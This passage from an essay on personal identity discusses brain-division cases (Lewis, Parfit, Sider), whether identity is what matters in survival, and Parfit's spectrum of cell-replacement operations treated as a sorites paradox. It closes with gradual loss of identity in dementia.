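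If you divide, there are two such collections. Both contain all the stages before the operation, but one adds all of Lefty's stages and the other adds all of Righty's. No person includes both sets of later stages, because Lefty's are not linked to Righty's in the right way. So there are two people throughout, who share their stages until the operation. Gilmore notes in *Homunculi are people too!* that this follows from Lewis's general definition of a person, which gives that definition an advantage over a clause added to deal with branching.

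Critics have doubted that stages exist. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, argues that they do. He starts from the claim that a person-stage could appear out of thin air and then vanish. Another could appear where it vanished, with exactly matching qualities. So there could be a whole world of stages with the same local qualities as ours at every point in space and time, and the same causal relations. Lewis thought nothing else could distinguish two worlds, so that world would be exactly like ours, and ours must contain stages too.

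Opponents can argue that something else could distinguish the two worlds. They might say that one lasting person is present at each moment in our world, whereas the other contains only a series of brief substitutes. Lewis didn't expect the argument to convert people who already doubted his premises, but it shows what they have to deny.

A more obvious objection is that there seems to be only one patient in the bed the day before the operation, just as there seems to be only one ship in the harbour. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit complains that Lewis counts two only because of what will happen later. This is like saying that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945. Lewis allowed that, when we are talking about a given time, we can count people who share their stages up to that time as one. This matches what we would ordinarily say, but on his view there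 are still two people in the bed.

Parfit also objects that Lewis's view doesn't give each person what they want. Suppose that Lefty dies soon after the operation and Righty lives for many years. Before the operation, they share the thought "let me survive". Lewis wanted to show that mental continuity and identity can both be what matters in survival, because two stages are mentally continuous whenever one person has both. The shared stage is continuous with Righty's old age, and both stages belong to one person, Righty. But Lefty, who also wanted to survive, will be dead.

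Lewis replied that Lefty can't have a wish that is only about himself. The one brain in the bed is thinking one thought, which can't be both a selfish wish for Lefty and a different selfish wish for Righty. If they know that they will divide, their wish has to be plural, either the strong wish that both of them survive or the weak wish that at least one does. If it were the strong wish, even Righty would not get what he wanted, although he lives for years. Lewis thought that Righty clearly does get what matters, so the wish must be mainly the weak one, and Righty's long life satisfies it for both of them.

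This rescues the match between continuity and identity, but it has a serious drawback. Lewis accepts that patients who don't know that they will divide have the ordinary wish "let me survive", and that nothing can satisfy it because "me" fails to pick out one person. He adds that they must also have, without realising it, the weak plural wish that at least one of them survives, and that the rest of us must have the same kind of wish. Most people would be surprised to learn that they had always wanted this.

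Sider prefers a different four-dimensionalist view, on which you are your present stage. "You will survive" then means that your present stage has a suitable relation to a later one. It can have that relation to both a Lefty stage and a Righty stage even though only one person is in the bed. The drawback is that the thing you call "I" strictly exists only for a moment.

Four-dimensionalism also makes it harder to say what any of us is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, your present stage belongs to many wholes. One consists of stages linked by psychological continuity, another of stages linked by direct connectedness, and another is an entire organism. These wholes may begin and end at different times. It is doubtful that "I" refers to exactly one of them, so there may be no single answer to what you are or how long you last.

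### A fact nobody could find out

In *Fission and Personal Identity over Time*, Merricks points out that if four-dimensionalism is true, division is no threat to the idea that questions about personal identity always have definite answers, since there are definitely two people, each with a definite history. The answers could also be definite if you are an indivisible soul. You couldn't become two people, but you might go with the left half of the brain, the right half, or neither.

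The objection is that nobody could ever find out whether you had become Lefty or Righty. Both would be equally sure of having been you, with equally good memories and half a brain each. If you became Lefty, a new soul would also have to arrive to be Righty. A believer can rightly reply that we have no right to expect every fact to be discoverable. But the soul's only role here is to make one answer correct, without giving anyone a reason to prefer it. Parfit thought such a view might have been true, but that we have no good evidence for it and some against it.

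### What matters in survival

Parfit responded to division by questioning why identity should matter so much. People normally assume that they have special reason to care about their future because it is theirs. He argued that what matters is psychological continuity and connectedness, which usually accompany identity but can occur without it.

In his argument from division, he first considers the operation in which only one half of the brain survives. The person who wakes up is you, so your relation to her contains everything that matters in survival. If the other transplant also succeeds, the first recipient still has the same half of your brain and the same memories, so your relation to her is unchanged and still contains what matters. But she can't be you, because the other recipient has an equal claim, so identity is not what matters.

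For comparison, Parfit imagines a community where children are always born as twins and suffer serious psychological harm if they grow up as only children. People there believe it is very important to have a twin. Then some parents start having triplets. These children don't have twins, but their parents have no reason to be upset, because having at least one sibling is what protects children from the harm.

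Parfit's second argument is based on what identity is. If personal identity consists in certain other facts, then only those facts can matter. The two ways of replacing a defective brain, for example, differ only in the order of removing and inserting parts, which seems unimportant in itself. Parfit concludes that if this is the only difference between his surviving and his ceasing to exist, then that difference doesn't matter either.

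Mark Johnston replied that the order might matter *because* it determines whether someone survives. He also pointed out that, if physicalism is true, everything consists in facts about particles, which have no importance in themselves, so similar reasoning would imply that nothing matters. Parfit answered that he had a closer relation between facts in mind. If we knew all about someone's physical and psychological continuity and understood the concept of a person, we could work out who was who, but we couldn't work out everything important about someone in the same way from the movements of particles.

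Johnston's first point is hard to dismiss. Someone who cares about surviving will naturally care about whatever their survival consists in, and Parfit's argument will persuade only those who already share his view of what identity is. The argument from division is stronger because it doesn't depend on that view. If you learned that Lefty would wake up in agony, you would probably be afraid, and it would be odd to feel relieved when a nurse told you the other transplant had succeeded too.

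The main objection to Parfit is that his conclusion is very hard to believe. If nobody alive tomorrow will be you, you seem to have lost everything that survival gives you. Lewis thought nobody could credibly deny that identity matters. Parfit admitted that the belief is compelling, and even that he would not look forward to the life of a replica who took over from him. He thought such attitudes came from the illusion that our existence is a deep further fact. He may be right, but calling this an illusion requires an independent argument against the further fact, and division alone doesn't provide one.

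### From you to Greta Garbo

Some cases are hard to decide even though there is only one successor. Parfit imagined a range of operations, which he called the Physical Spectrum. In each one, surgeons replace a proportion of your cells with exact duplicates, all at once. The proportion ranges from none of your cells to all of them. People who think they would survive teletransportation can accept that they would survive every one of these operations.

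The Combined Spectrum removes that option. Here the new cells are not exact duplicates, and the more of them the surgeons use, the less the resulting person is like you in body and mind. At the far end, they destroy your body and make a replica of the film star Greta Garbo, with none of your cells, memories or character. According to Pomona College's *Parfit's combined spectrum*, the case is meant to challenge Bernard Williams's claim that questions about personal identity must have definite answers.

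It works like the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but if you remove enough grains, no heap is left. Let *S*(*n*) mean that you would survive an operation that replaced *n* cells, and let *N* be the number of cells in your body.

1. *S*(0) is true, because an operation that replaces nothing leaves you as you were.
2. For every *n*, if *S*(*n*) is true, then *S*(*n* + 1) is true, because one more cell can't make the difference.
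3. Therefore *S*(*N*) is true, and the replica of Garbo is you.
4. But the replica of Garbo is not you.

A body has some 30 trillion cells, so the argument takes about 30 trillion steps, each of which seems safe. The steps compare separate operations, so nobody turns into Garbo by degrees. This is an important difference from the ship, whose carpenters replace its parts one after another. A defender of gradual replacement can't say here that each new part had time to become part of the whole before the next replacement.

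Almost everyone accepts the first and last claims, so the problem must be with the second. There are three main suggestions about what is wrong with it.

### A hidden line, no answer, or a decision

Perhaps the second claim is false because there is a sharp line. You would survive the replacement of some exact number of cells but not of one more. Believers in souls can explain the line by saying the soul leaves at that point. Some philosophers accept sharp lines without believing in souls, because they think all vague words have precise limits we can't discover. On this view, there is also an exact number of grains below which a heap is no longer a heap.

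Parfit finds the line hard to believe in, and adds that no experiment could locate it. In the Physical Spectrum, the person who woke up would believe that he was Parfit however many cells the surgeons had replaced. In the Combined Spectrum, the replicas become less confident that they are Parfit as they become more like Garbo, but a person's confidence does not determine who she is. Those who accept sharp lines without believing in souls also have to explain how the ordinary use of "same person" could pick out one number from 30 trillion. They can answer that nobody has a complete theory of how use determines meaning, but this leaves the line unexplained.

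The second suggestion is that identity is indeterminate in the middle of the range, where it is neither true nor false that you would survive. The second claim is then not true, even though no operation that you would definitely survive is immediately followed by one that would definitely kill you. Parfit held this view and also thought that the question of survival is empty in such cases. He compared it to asking whether he still has the same audio system after replacing half of its components. Once he knows which components he has replaced, he knows everything that happened and only has to choose how to describe it.

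Most people find this much harder to accept about themselves. If the person who wakes up will be in pain, it seems that either you will feel the pain or you won't. Parfit answers that someone made partly of your cells will be in pain, and that "you will feel it" and "you won't" are two ways of describing that same outcome. His view is coherent, but to accept it, a frightened patient must believe that she has nothing more to learn about whether the pain will be hers.

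Indeterminacy also doesn't get rid of sharp lines completely. If there is a range of operations with no definite answer, we can ask where the range begins. An exact starting point would be as hard to believe in as the original line. If the starting point is itself indeterminate, we can ask where that indeterminacy begins. Vagueness about heaps and baldness raises the same difficulty, so it is not a special reason to reject indeterminacy about people.

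The third suggestion is that our conventions settle the matter. A parliament could decide that a patient survives if surgeons replace less than half of her body, just as an insurer could decide that an audio system is the same if the new parts cost less than half the original price. Parfit accepted that the law might need such rules, but called them "mere decisions" rather than discoveries. Conventionalists go further and hold that our practices or attitudes partly determine whether someone survives. In the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Chinese classic, people who fall ill calmly welcome the prospect of becoming a rooster or a cartwheel. A conventionalist could say that someone with that attitude would literally survive the change.

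Chisholm's point about tomorrow's operation is the main objection. Suppose surgeons are going to replace 55% of a woman's cells, and parliament raises the legal limit from 50% to 60% while she is in the waiting room. It would be strange for her to be relieved that she was now going to live, or newly afraid of the pain afterwards. A conventionalist can reply that conventions are too deep in our thinking for one vote to change them. But the problem would remain even if the change took a century, because her expectation of pain doesn't seem to be about anybody's habits of speech.

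Of the three, indeterminacy seems the most plausible to anyone who doesn't believe in souls. It doesn't require a single cell to make an undetectable difference between survival and death, or let parliaments decide whether someone has survived. Parfit went further and concluded that even in ordinary cases, where there is an answer, someone who knew all the facts about continuity would learn nothing more about reality from being told who was who. One can accept that some cases are borderline without accepting this. There may be no exact moment when night becomes day, but it is still a fact that London is dark at midnight.

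### Slow decline

The gradual change into Greta Garbo is imaginary, but dementia can remove most of someone's psychology in very small steps. The woman discussed earlier loses one in a thousand of her remaining psychological links every day. If she survived only as long as she had at least a tenth of the links she had at diagnosis, she would cease to exist on day 2,302, a little over six years later (0.999^2,301 is just above 0.1, and 0.999^2,302 is just below it). It is very hard to believe that she existed the day before but not on that day. Anyone who makes survival depend on keeping enough links should probably accept that, for a long period, it is indeterminate whether she still exists.

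Animalism, embodied mind accounts and phenomenal accounts may have borderline cases too, because life and the capacity for consciousness can fail gradually. But on these accounts the uncertain period would come near the end of her life, whereas on the psychological account it could cover years in which she is awake and talking to visitors.

Even if she definitely exists, her connection with her earlier self can weaken. Parfit noted that this happens in ordinary lives, since our memories, plans and attachments change as we age. He thought it could be rational to care less about a distant future in which less of our present self will remain. Like McMahan's similar view, this is more convincing for plans and ambitions than for pain.

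Parfit himself thought that some questions are never merely verbal, such as whether a creature is unconscious or in great pain. So even if it were indeterminate whether the patient is the woman who fell ill, it could still be a fact that the patient is suffering and needs help.
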